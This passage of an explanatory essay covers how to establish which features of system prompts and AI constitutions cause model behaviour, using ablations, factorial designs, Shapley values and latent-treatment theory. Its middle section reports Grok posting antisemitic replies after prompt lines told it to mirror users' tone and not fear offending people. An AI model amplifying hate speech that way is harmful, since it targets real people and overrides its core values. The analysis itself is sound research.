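# Identifying which features of instructions and constitutions cause a language model's behavior

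## System prompts, constitutions and what a causal claim about them means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns text. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and customer-service agents on such models, and they control these products largely by describing in ordinary prose how the model should act. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before a conversation for how the model should behave in it. A constitution is a longer document that describes how a model should behave in general, and developers use it mainly in training. OpenAI calls its document of this sort a "model spec", a term that Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude, considers just as good.

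Developers and commentators often name a particular line, principle or style of writing as the cause of a behavior. That is a causal claim, and it needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that a drug lowered a patient's blood pressure.

Anthropic's Claude apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation. According to *System prompts*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, this text gives Claude up-to-date information, such as the company's current products, and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually. Some lines are much narrower. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* quotes one that directs Claude to number every letter explicitly before it reports a count, evidently because people ask how many R's there are in "raspberry". Businesses that build on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, write their own system prompts. *Claude's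 Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline whose prompt includes the line "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to", to show that an instruction can look odd and still have a sound business reason.

Anthropic published that constitution on January 21, 2026. In an early passage, Askell and colleagues weigh clear rules against good judgment. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder to talk a model out of, but they fail in situations that nobody foresaw. Askell and colleagues write that they "generally favor cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", and they try to explain the rules they do want. They worry that training a model to follow a narrow, unexplained rule may affect its behavior more broadly. For example, if Claude is trained to "Always recommend professional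 help when discussing emotional topics", even in the unusual cases where this does the person no good, it might become generally more concerned with covering itself than with the needs of the person it is talking to.

### Two routes from text to behavior

A system prompt affects the model's behavior at the time of use. The model receives the prompt and the user's message together as one input, and every word of the reply depends on both. If the operator removes the prompt, it no longer affects new conversations.

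A constitution can work the same way, since a developer could paste it in front of a conversation. Carlsmith thinks its more important use is in creating and grading training data. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude itself uses the constitution to produce documents that help a model learn the constitution's content, conversations in which it might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Training on this material changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so the trained model can behave differently even when the constitution is not in its input.

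A constitution used in training affects behavior less directly than a system prompt does. Carlsmith points out that a word such as "ethical" in the constitution has its effect through whatever Claude takes the word to mean while generating training data. The same talk lists other influences on the finished model, including training techniques that Anthropic does not publish. Carlsmith describes Anthropic's aim as a model that has internalized values such as honesty and does not stop to consult the constitution about them. If training achieves this, editing the constitution afterward changes nothing until someone trains the model again.

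Testing whether a constitution caused a behavior requires different experiments from testing whether a system prompt did. The system prompt is the simpler case, and it is enough to show what "caused" should mean.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians usually define a causal effect through potential outcomes. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, set out the standard version before adapting it to documents. Take a unit, which might be a patient, a voter or a conversation, and label it *i*. Suppose there are two treatments, A and B. The unit has one outcome that would occur under A, written Yᵢ(A), and one that would occur under B, written Yᵢ(B). The effect of B rather than A on that unit is the difference Yᵢ(B) − Yᵢ(A). The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over a stated population:

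ATE = E[Yᵢ(B) − Yᵢ(A)]

The average effect of a system prompt depends on the population of conversations. A prompt may change replies to stranded passengers but not replies about seat upgrades, so its average effect over the first kind of conversation would differ from its average over both.

Each human subject yields only one of the two outcomes, because a voter who has read one biography of a candidate cannot go back and read another one fresh. Experimenters get around this problem with three assumptions, which Egami and colleagues state formally. First, the treatment must be independent of the potential outcomes, so that the people who got A and the people who got B differ only by chance. Second, every treatment must have some probability of occurring. Third, one unit's treatment must not affect another unit's outcome, as it would if voters in the two groups discussed what they had read.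 This third assumption also rules out hidden versions of a treatment, where two people who supposedly received the same thing in fact received different things. Proper randomization guarantees the first two assumptions but not the third.

A language model is a far more convenient experimental subject than a person. A researcher can run a conversation under prompt A, then run the same conversation under prompt B, and the model will have no memory of the first run. Because both conditions use the same conversations, the researcher doesn't have to assume that two separate groups are comparable.

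Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same input can give different replies on different runs. Each conversation under a given prompt therefore has some probability of producing a behavior, and a single reply is only one sample. Enough runs can estimate that probability as precisely as needed.

Following the rule against interference still takes some care, because one test would leak into the next if the product stored memories across chats or if several test questions shared one long chat. Hidden versions of the treatment are also a hazard. Anthropic periodically updates the system prompt of its apps, and for current models it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which applies to some of the chats with web search turned off. Outsiders cannot read the versions used in other chats. Someone who tests an added instruction in the app is adding it to a text they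 have not fully seen, and that text may change during the experiment. The API, through which developers send text to the model directly, is a better place for an experiment because those updates do not reach it.

Researchers also use language models as stand-ins for human subjects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines when that is legitimate and reviews mixed evidence. In one comparison covering 156 published studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. An experiment on how a system prompt affects a model avoids this problem because the model is itself the subject, so its replies don't need to resemble a person's. Researchers still need to establish whether the results carry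 over to other conversations and other models.

### Two prompts and a thousand replies

Suppose an airline has two candidate system prompts (the prompts and numbers here are invented). Prompt A is terse and tells the model not to discuss the weather, without giving a reason. Prompt B is a rewrite by a different employee. It keeps the prohibition but explains that customers might mistake a remark about the weather for an official forecast of delays. It also includes the word "please" and is about twice as long. The airline samples 500 real customer messages that mention a storm, runs each one once under each prompt, and counts the replies that don't discuss the weather.

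Under prompt A, 390 of 500 replies do so, or 78%. Under prompt B, 435 of 500 do, or 87%. The estimated average treatment effect of using B instead of A is 0.87 − 0.78 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

How far could chance have moved that figure? The usual measure is the standard error, roughly the amount by which the estimate would typically vary if the airline repeated the whole exercise with new messages and new replies. For two separate samples it is

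√(0.78 × 0.22 / 500 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 500) ≈ 0.024

An approximate 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from about 4 to about 14 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

This formula ignores the fact that both prompts faced the same messages. Some messages make weather talk likely under any prompt, and comparing message by message takes that shared difficulty out. Say that on 70 messages only prompt B kept the reply off the weather, on 25 only prompt A did, and on the other 405 the two prompts came out alike. The estimate is still (70 − 25) / 500 = 0.09. The standard error of the paired comparison is

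√((0.19 − 0.09²) / 500) ≈ 0.019

where 0.19 is the share of messages on which the prompts disagreed. The interval shrinks to roughly 5 to 13 points at no extra cost. This is a practical benefit of being able to rerun a subject, and experiments on people can seldom match it.

The airline can get a more precise estimate by collecting more replies. With 5,000 messages and the same percentages, even the cruder formula gives a standard error below 0.008. Estimating the effect of swapping one exact text for another is therefore close to a solved statistical problem, provided that the messages represent the ones the airline cares about and that its scoring of replies is sound.

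### What more replies cannot settle

An employee concludes from the result that giving the model a reason works better than giving it a bare order. This may be true, but the experiment does not show it, and neither would a larger experiment with the same two prompts.

This is a problem of identification rather than estimation. An effect is identified when the data from a design, together with stated assumptions, determine a single value for it. Estimation means approximating that value from limited data. With an unlimited number of replies, estimation problems would disappear, and any remaining uncertainty would be a failure of identification.

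Prompt B differs from prompt A in at least three ways: it gives a reason, it is more polite, and it is longer. Suppose, to keep things simple, that each of these makes its own contribution and that the contributions add up:

reason + politeness + length = 0.09

Even with infinitely many replies, which would give the right-hand side exactly, the airline would still have one equation with three unknowns. The reason could account for all nine points, or politeness could account for all nine and the reason for none. The reason could even add fifteen points, with the extra length subtracting six. All of these fit the data equally well. The equation also assumes that the contributions add up, which would be false if, for example, a reason helped only in a long prompt.

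Egami and colleagues make the same distinction with biographies of political candidates. An experimenter can compare two complete biographies, much as companies compare web pages in A/B tests. But social scientists nearly always want to know the effect of a particular feature, such as a mention of military service, which a biography can include in a great many ways. Because the experimenter assigns whole texts, randomizing who reads which text does not separate the effect of that feature from the effects of everything else in the text.

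The central question about steering models with prose is when a measured difference in a model's behavior under two texts can be attributed to a feature that only one of them has.

### This text, this line, this kind of instruction

Three claims about prompts and constitutions are easy to confuse: that the text caused a behavior, that a specific line in it caused the behavior, and that instructions of that kind cause such behavior.

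The claim about the text compares one complete document with another. The airline's nine points support a claim of this sort. Comparing prompt B with no system prompt would support another, with a different answer. Askell and colleagues also make a claim at this level when they write that the constitution's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Taken loosely, this is hard to doubt, given how much training data Anthropic produces with the document, but a causal claim also needs an alternative for comparison, and this one has none. Claude trained on this constitution might differ a good deal from a Claude trained on none, and only a little from a Claude trained on the list of standalone principles that Anthropic used before. Finding out requires training models on each, so the experimental unit becomes a training run, which is expensive to repeat.

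A causal claim about a single line concerns what that line adds when the rest of the document stays the same. Readers of published system prompts often make such claims, usually by inference from what the writer seems to have intended. Simon Willison, who has annotated several of Claude's prompts, suggests that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do before it was told to stop. This probably explains why a line is there, but it doesn't show whether the line works, or whether a newer model would still need an instruction to count the letters in "raspberry" correctly. The natural test is to delete the line and see whether the behavior changes, though the result may depend on what the rest of the prompt contains.

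Claims about a kind of instruction are the most useful, because only they can guide the writing of a new text, but they are also the hardest to support. Anthropic made one when it announced the constitution, saying that a thorough explanation of intentions and reasons makes training more likely to cultivate good values. Carlsmith makes a similar claim about prompts, recommending that people tell a model a good deal about what they want and why. One claim concerns training and the other prompting, so one could be true without the other. For example, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to follow an operator's restrictive instructions even when no reason is given, as long as there is plausibly a legitimate one. To the extent that training succeeds in this, explaining the airline's weather rule should make little difference.

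The constitution expects a mix of good judgment and a few well-understood rules to generalize better than rules "imposed as unexplained constraints". This comparison changes both the number of rules and whether they are explained, much as the airline's rewrite changed both politeness and reasons. Askell and colleagues present the claim as their view rather than a finding. Carlsmith more bluntly describes the evidence behind such choices as "scanty, underdeveloped, often non-public".

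None of the three claims guarantees the others. Prompt B can beat prompt A even if the reason it states contributes nothing. Reasons can help on average across hundreds of prompts and still do harm in prompt B. To test the general claim, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which texts count as giving a reason (Egami and colleagues call this a codebook function) and many texts of both kinds. The airline has a thousand replies, but only one prompt that gives a reason and one that does not.

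## What deleting a line from a prompt shows

To find out what one line of a system prompt does, a developer can delete it, run the same conversations again and compare the replies. Machine-learning researchers call this an ablation, or "leave-one-out" when they remove each component in turn. A 30-line prompt needs only 31 versions, the complete one and one for each missing line.

Let N stand for all the lines of the prompt, and v(N) for how often the model shows some behavior when it receives all of them, averaged over a stated set of tasks and over the model's own randomness. The deletion effect of line *i* is

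D(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

A deletion test estimates an average treatment effect in which the two treatments are complete prompts, one with the line and one without it. The result describes only that exact wording, in that prompt, for one model on one set of tasks. xAI and Anthropic have both published findings from deletion tests after something went wrong, and in both cases the line's context matters as much as the line itself.

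### Grok's "operative lines"

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled it the same day. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reproduces much of the company's later explanation, which was that an update on the evening of July 7 had added deprecated instructions to the bot's input. The update stayed live for 16 hours.

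xAI wrote that it had conducted "multiple ablations and experiments" and had identified three operative lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to "reply to the post just like a human" and keep things engaging. In xAI's account these lines led Grok to ignore its core values for the sake of an engaging reply, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech.

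Few companies publish this much after an incident. xAI printed all eleven added instructions, including the eight it did not blame. But it did not report how often Grok produced offensive replies with the three blamed lines in place, or how often without them. It also did not say whether its engineers had deleted the lines one at a time, deleted them together, or added each one to a clean prompt.

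Other parts of Grok's prompt had changed in the same days. Fortune (2025) reported new instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that Grok could substantiate. In *No, Grok, No*, written before xAI's explanation came out, the blogger thezvi did not believe that the one line then under suspicion could have caused the posts. Thezvi thought the same line would not have had that effect in the system prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The post also quotes an observer who noticed that a larger edit two days earlier had removed lines about treating X posts and search results with caution, and suspected that xAI had also retrained the model.

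None of this contradicts xAI's finding, because deleting a line tests its effect with everything else held fixed. The three lines could have been harmless in June's prompt but harmful in July's. In that case, removing the cautions caused the posts as much as the lines did, and a test that only deleted lines from the July prompt could not have shown this. Retraining is harder to rule out, though thezvi cites reports that Grok's private chat behaved normally while the public bot did not, which suggests that something in the public bot's context was responsible.

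### Claude Code's length limit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, calls tools to read files or run tests and writes text to the user between these calls. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regressions, and Anthropic shipped the line with the new model on April 16, 2026.

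Users were complaining about quality, partly because of two unrelated faults in the preceding weeks, so complaints alone could not have shown that the line was causing problems. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic restored the earlier prompt on April 20 and concluded that the line had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

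The strength of a 3% drop is hard to judge because Anthropic gives no error bars and doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or whether 3% means percentage points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of AI agents on a coding benchmark. The score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and standard deviations were above 1.5 points even at the setting meant to minimize randomness.

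Suppose Anthropic's evaluation had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the company ran it once per prompt. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points, and a drop of three points or more would appear by luck about 8% of the time. Across ten evaluations, at least one such drop would be more likely than not. Luck is less plausible here because the drop appeared for two models. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of ten evaluations would fall three points or more for both is only about 6%.

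The evidence is decent but not conclusive. It was enough for Anthropic to revert the line, because the line's benefit was shorter output and losing that did little harm.

The words "in combination" are harder to interpret. They might mean that several edits each did a little harm that added up, or that the length limit was harmless until it was combined with another edit. Anthropic has not listed the other edits, so outsiders cannot rerun the combination.

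### Why one deletion at a time can mislead

In an invented example, a behavior occurs in 2% of replies when the prompt contains neither line A nor line B. The lines might be substitutes, with either one enough to raise the rate to 40%, or both might be needed.

| Lines in the prompt | Either line is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| A only | 40% | 2% |
| B only | 40% | 2% |
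| A and B | 40% | 40% |

If line A and line B are each enough to keep the rate of the behavior at 40%, deleting only one of them doesn't change the rate, so each deletion has a measured effect of zero. A developer who removed every line with no measured effect would delete both, and the rate would fall by 38 points to 2%.

This kind of redundancy is common in real prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions, so Claude Code's guidance on a tool could appear in both the system prompt and the tool's description. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents, where leave-one-out gives an agent no credit if the team contains a clone of it.

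Deleting lines in groups avoids the problem of duplicate lines masking each other's effects. For its newer models, Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Because the company tested what remained, that result holds even if the deleted lines duplicated one another. But Anthropic also rewrote some instructions, so the test did not isolate the effect of deletion. For example, it replaced a strict rule against most code comments with a request to match the surrounding code.

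If both lines are necessary, single deletions instead assign too much credit. Deleting either A or B lowers the rate from 40% to 2%, so each line appears responsible for all 38 points, and their credits add up to 76. *llmSHAP* (2025) proves that credits from single deletions need not add up to the total effect. *TracLLM* (2025) gives an example in which a model concludes from two texts that "Alice is taller than Charlie". If one text compares Alice with Bob and the other compares Bob with Charlie, neither supports the conclusion alone.

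A developer can tell the two cases apart by also adding each line, alone, to a prompt that contains neither. If the lines are substitutes, adding either one changes the result by 38 points, while deleting either one from the full prompt has no effect. If both lines are necessary, deleting either one changes the result by 38 points, and adding just one has no effect.

xAI's phrase "operative lines" fits either pattern. If any one of its three lines was enough, deleting them singly would have shown nothing, and the engineers must have found them some other way. If Grok misbehaved only with all three, deleting any one would have stopped the posts. xAI deleted the entire added set, which is a sound fix in both cases, but someone hoping to reuse one of those lines in another product would need to know which case it was.

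### Testing combinations

A full factorial design runs every subset of the lines. With two lines that means the four prompts in the table, from which the developer can compute the interaction directly:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

This comes to −38 points for the substitutes and +38 for the necessary pair. It would be zero if each line added the same amount with or without the other.

Every extra line doubles the number of prompts a full factorial needs. Grok's eleven added instructions have 2,048 subsets, and a 30-line prompt has more than a billion. Full factorials are therefore practical only when there are few components or each reply takes very little compute. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, ran 8,192 prompts to study how two small models handle the single sum "3+2=". This was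 feasible because the models had to produce only one token, the unit in which models write text, for each prompt. The components were seven alternative instructions and ten worked examples, half of them wrong. Wrong examples lowered both models' performance, and correct ones did not always improve it.

To save money, statisticians have long used fractional designs, which run only a chosen portion of the subsets. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that these designs cannot estimate some higher-order interactions, so experimenters drop those that prior knowledge makes unlikely. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) adapt the idea to prompts that can hold only a few components at once. They screen fifteen candidates for a math task, three at a time, choosing combinations so that each component, and each pair, appears about equally often. There are 455 ways to choose three from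 fifteen, compared with 32,768 subsets in all. This design suits someone assembling a short prompt, but it doesn't directly measure the effect of deleting one line from a prompt that contains all fifteen.

### Averaging over the rest of the prompt

Political scientists face a similar problem when they ask survey respondents to choose between, say, two candidates whose age, party and profession vary at random. They usually estimate the average marginal component effect, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability of a choice when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over the joint distribution of the others.

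The experimenter could flip a coin for each line of a prompt to decide whether to include it, then compare the replies to prompts with and without line A. In the invented example, half of the prompts without A contain B. If the lines are substitutes, A adds 38 points when B is absent and nothing when B is present. If both lines are necessary, A adds 38 points when B is present and nothing when B is absent. The average is 19 points in both cases.

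A's average effect depends on how often B appears. If B is in 90% of the prompts, the effect falls to 3.8 points for the substitutes and rises to 34.2 for the necessary pair. If B is in all of them, the average equals the deletion effect, which is zero for the substitutes and 38 for the necessary pair. A deletion test is therefore a special case of the average marginal component effect that gives all the weight to the prompt the developer already has.

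This method scales well because every random prompt provides information about every line. If the behavior occurs in about 30% of replies, 2,000 replies to freshly drawn prompts give each line's average effect a standard error of about two percentage points, whether there are five lines or fifty. Some combinations make no sense, such as an exception without the rule it modifies. Leaving these out is reasonable, but *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) notes that restricting the randomization changes how to interpret the estimates, because each effect is then averaged over a different set of prompts.

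Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *Compositional RL* (2026) describes the calculation, which adds the members one at a time, records how much each one changes the total, and averages those changes over every possible order. When the members are lines of a prompt, their shares always sum to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one. Interchangeable lines get equal shares, and a line that never changes anything gets zero. With two lines, the Shapley value equals the coin-flip average, so A and B get 19 points each in both cases. With three lines, the two measures can differ. If all three are necessary, each has a deletion effect of 38 points, a coin-flip average of 9.5 and a Shapley value of about 12.7.

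| Method | Either line is enough | Both are necessary | Prompts for k lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting each line | 0 and 0 | 38 and 38 | k + 1 |
| Adding each line alone | 38 and 38 | 0 and 0 | k + 1 |
| Average marginal component effect (coin flips) | 19 and 19 | 19 and 19 | a random sample |
| Shapley value | 19 and 19 | 19 and 19 | 2ᵏ, or a random sample of orders |
| Interaction, from the full factorial | −38 | +38 | 2ᵏ |

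Shapley values are useful for dividing credit, but a line's large share does not mean that removing it would change anything. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that a fully redundant component can still receive half the credit. One remedy is to recompute the value with another component held in place, as *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) does for adjectives in prompts. When line B is always present, line A's value is zero if the two lines are substitutes and 38 if both are necessary.

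Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, wrote five blocks of system prompt (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) and tested all 32 subsets on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The task was HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, and each answer was scored from 0 to 1. Deleting the structured-reasoning block from the full prompt lowered the average score by 0.068. Adding it to a prompt with only the tool-use block also lowered the score, by 0.067. Its Shapley value was +0.028. The effects of deleting each block from the full prompt sum to 0.204, but the full prompt scored only 0.163 higher than the empty one. The Shapley values sum to that difference, apart from rounding.

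Those scores come from one random seed, and some are unreliable. Deleting the memory block raised the full prompt's score by 0.044 in that run but lowered it by 0.007 on average over ten seeds. Liu also found that a purely additive model explains 92% of the variation among the 32 scores. But the presence or absence of tool use alone accounts for about 86%, partly because that block also contained the command for submitting an answer. The other four blocks could therefore interact substantially without making the fit much worse, so Liu's inference that developers can assess components independently is too strong.

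Which measure to use depends on the decision. The deletion effect is the right measure for deciding whether to remove a line from a prompt already in use, and averaging over prompts that nobody will run doesn't help. Choosing a line for many future prompts requires the average effect over prompts like those. When lines seem to overlap, a few extra tests of pairs and groups are usually more useful than a full set of Shapley values.

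### Other tasks and other models

All of these methods can detect effects only on the tasks the developer runs them on. Anthropic's weeks of testing before April 16 may have been competent for the evaluations they covered, but those evaluations apparently did not include a task on which the length limit did harm, as the later, broader set did.

Liu found large differences between tasks. Reflection had a Shapley value close to zero on HotpotQA and +0.065 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Results also differed between models. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.072 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and raised it by 0.072 on the 70-billion-parameter one, though the larger model's result comes from a single seed. On Claude Haiku 4.5, prompts with one to five blocks scored almost the same.

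Grok's politics varied by topic in a similar way. The New York Times asked Grok questions under successive system prompts, and The Decoder reports that by July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so a tester who asked only about abortion could have concluded that the prompt changes did very little.

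Rare behaviors are the hardest to catch. If a line causes an offensive reply once in every thousand ordinary posts, a test of 1,000 of them will miss it more than a third of the time. The behavior is easier to detect in hostile threads, and xAI checked its fix by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's offensive replies. But the effect measured on hostile threads can be far larger than the effect on everyday traffic.

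### What the deleted line contained

xAI blamed the harm on an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user. No line in the added set had those words. The phrase is xAI's interpretation of the line about understanding a post's tone, context and language, so xAI was attributing the harm to that line's meaning. But deleting a line also removes its exact wording, length and place in the prompt, so the ablation alone cannot show that the meaning was responsible.

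Anthropic could justify reverting its prompt without answering that question, because it had evidence that Claude Code did better without the length limit. But the deleted text set one limit for notes between tool calls and another for final answers, gave both as exact numbers, and allowed an exception only for final answers. An engineer who wants a replacement that shortens the output without making the code worse cannot tell from the 3% drop whether to raise the numbers, remove the limit on notes, or ask for brevity without giving numbers.

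## From a piece of wording to a feature, and the other features that come with it

An engineer who wants a better length limit for Claude Code needs to know about features that many texts could share, such as asking for brevity or stating an exact number. To measure a feature's effect, researchers first have to decide which texts have it. "Keep answers under 100 words" states a number, but "answer in one short paragraph" is a borderline case.

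Two of Egami's co-authors, Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, worked out what a study of a feature requires. They start with the codebook function, g, which takes a text and returns 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A person's judgment, a word list or a trained classifier can all serve as g, provided that the answer depends only on the text. If conversation *i* receives the text Xᵢ, its value for the feature is

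Zᵢ = g(Xᵢ)

For the airline, g might return 1 for every system prompt that explains at least one of its rules. Countless prompts would meet that condition, and they could differ in almost every other way.

Fong and Grimmer call Z a latent treatment because nobody can change it without changing the text that carries it. A drug company can leave the active ingredient out of a pill without changing the pill's size or color, but adding a reason to a prompt means adding words, which have their own length, tone and vocabulary. Schwitter, Bach and Klamm (2026) write in *Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology* that researchers who run experiments with written scenarios rarely acknowledge that their treatments are latent.

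All the other features of the text that affect the outcome go into a second variable,

Bᵢ = h(Xᵢ)

The researcher chooses g but does not know h. For the airline, B could include length, politeness, the order of the rules, and properties nobody has thought of. A confounding feature is anything in B that varies with Z and also affects the outcome.

### Four assumptions

The quantity of interest is still an average treatment effect, but now it's the effect of a feature. For each combination *b* of the other features, take the difference in average outcome between texts with the feature and texts without it. Then average these differences according to how common each combination is:

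ATE = Σ_b (E[Yᵢ(1, b)] − E[Yᵢ(0, b)]) × Pr(Bᵢ = b)

This averages over the other features of the text, as the average marginal component effect averages over the other lines of the prompt.

What researchers usually calculate is simpler. They take the average outcome for all texts with the feature and subtract the average for all texts without it:

E[Yᵢ | Zᵢ = 1] − E[Yᵢ | Zᵢ = 0]

Fong and Grimmer prove that this raw comparison equals the average treatment effect if four assumptions hold.

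1. The outcome of a conversation depends only on the text that this conversation received. If X and X′ are two ways of handing out texts to all the conversations, and conversation *i* gets the same text in both, then Yᵢ(X) = Yᵢ(X′).
2. The choice of text is independent of how the conversation would turn out, and every text has some chance of being chosen: Yᵢ(x) ⊥ Xᵢ and Pr(Xᵢ = x) > 0 for every text x.
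3. Z and B together cover everything in the text that matters. If g(x) = g(x′) and h(x) = h(x′), then texts x and x′ have the same average outcome. In addition, every combination of other features occurs both with and without the feature studied: 0 < Pr(Zᵢ = 1 | Bᵢ = b) < 1. This second part is called overlap.
4. Either the other features are independent of the one studied, so that Pr(Zᵢ = z, Bᵢ = b) = Pr(Zᵢ = z) × Pr(Bᵢ = b), or they have no effect on the average outcome, so that E[Yᵢ(z, b)] = E[Yᵢ(z, b′)] for all values.

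The first two restate Egami and colleagues' conditions for an ordinary experiment, and a careful test of a language model can meet them. But both concern only which conversation gets which text, not what the texts contain. If the people who wrote the prompts tended to put reasons into long ones, shuffling the prompts among conversations doesn't change that.

Even perfect randomization of texts, such as prompts, therefore does not by itself identify the effect of a feature. The researcher also needs the fourth assumption, unless several biases happen to cancel out. Fong and Grimmer point out that this assumption has the same form as the one behind non-experimental studies, such as a comparison of the health of people who do and don't drink coffee. In that comparison, the omitted factors must be either unrelated to coffee drinking or irrelevant to health.

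The third assumption requires an h detailed enough to include everything that affects the outcome, yet coarse enough that texts with and without the feature can still match. If h recorded the entire text word for word, it would miss nothing that matters, but overlap would fail, because one exact text cannot both give a reason and not give one. Fong and Grimmer make this objection to earlier work in computer science that tried to hold the text itself constant. Nobody can test directly whether an h that meets both requirements exists for a given set of texts, though Fong and Grimmer find it plausible.

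### Reasons and length

Suppose the airline's parent company has several hundred system prompts that all contain the same rules. A researcher assigns them to conversations at random and counts how often the model breaks a rule. Z is whether the prompt gives reasons, and B is whether the rest of the prompt is long. No other feature of the prompt affects that count. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Share of prompts | Conversations with a broken rule |
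|---|---|---|
| Short, no reasons | 0.4 | 30% |
| Long, no reasons | 0.1 | 20% |
| Short, with reasons | 0.1 | 28% |
| Long, with reasons | 0.4 | 18% |

Reasons lower the rate of rule-breaking from 30% to 28% among short prompts and from 20% to 18% among long prompts. The true effect is −2 points in both groups, so the average treatment effect is also −2 points.

The raw comparison mixes short and long prompts. Of the prompts with reasons, 80% are long, so their average rate is 0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 18 = 20%. Of the prompts without reasons, only 20% are long, so their average rate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28%. The difference is −8 points, four times the true effect.

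The extra six points come from length. A long prompt lowers rule-breaking by 10 points, and long prompts are 60 percentage points more common among those with reasons:

−2 + (−10 × 0.6) = −8

More conversations would only narrow the confidence interval around −8. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) likewise found that simple estimates of a text feature's effect are substantially biased, because a text carries the treatment and other relevant information together.

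A confounding feature can even reverse the sign of the apparent effect. If reasons raised rule-breaking by two points, to 32% in short prompts and 22% in long ones, the raw comparison would still show a four-point drop. The company would then add reasons to its prompts and slightly increase rule-breaking.

The raw comparison in the original example would be correct if either half of the fourth assumption held. If each of the four kinds of prompt made up a quarter of the total, half the prompts in each group would be long, the averages would be 23% and 25%, and the comparison would give −2. It would also give −2 with the original shares if length had no effect and the rate were 30% for all prompts without reasons and 28% for all prompts with them.

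Whether length matters in real prompts depends on the task. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested instruction files of 25 to 500 lines, which Claude Code reads at the start of a session. Each file told the model to begin every new or modified function with a certain comment. File size made no detectable difference to compliance, and the data were at least ten times as probable if size had no effect as under the alternative McMillan tested. But McMillan deliberately chose a trivially simple rule. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) doubled the length of a small model's system prompt by repeating its text. The model's score on a tool-use benchmark rose only from 22.9 to 23.6, while a prompt of about the same length with new instructions scored 37.5. Each prompt was run only once, but run-to-run variation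 of up to 3% cannot explain a gap of 14 points.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), however, found lower compliance with a longer instruction. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, they asked nine models for answers with an exact number of words. Compliance was 54.9% when the instruction read "Answer using exactly N words", and 48.2% for a longer sentence with the same meaning. So someone studying reasons in prompts can't assume that length is harmless just because it was harmless for a code comment.

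Confounding can also hide part of an effect. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that models followed a smaller share of their rules as the number of rules in a prompt grew from 10 to 160. The same five rules appeared in every prompt, and they were harder than the rest. They made up half of the shortest list but only 3% of the longest, so the average rule became easier as the list grew. If the average difficulty had stayed constant, the share of rules followed would probably have fallen further.

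Some things that vary with a feature are part of it rather than confounders. Fong and Grimmer advise against treating the consequences of a feature as separate from it, and give the example of a negative advertisement, whose tone is part of what makes it negative. Similarly, a reason adds words to a prompt, and those words are part of the treatment, so the example above counts only the length of the rest of the prompt. An airline that wants to know what happens if it adds explanations should include the added length in the treatment, but a researcher asking whether the explanatory content causes the effect should not.

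### Features that always change together

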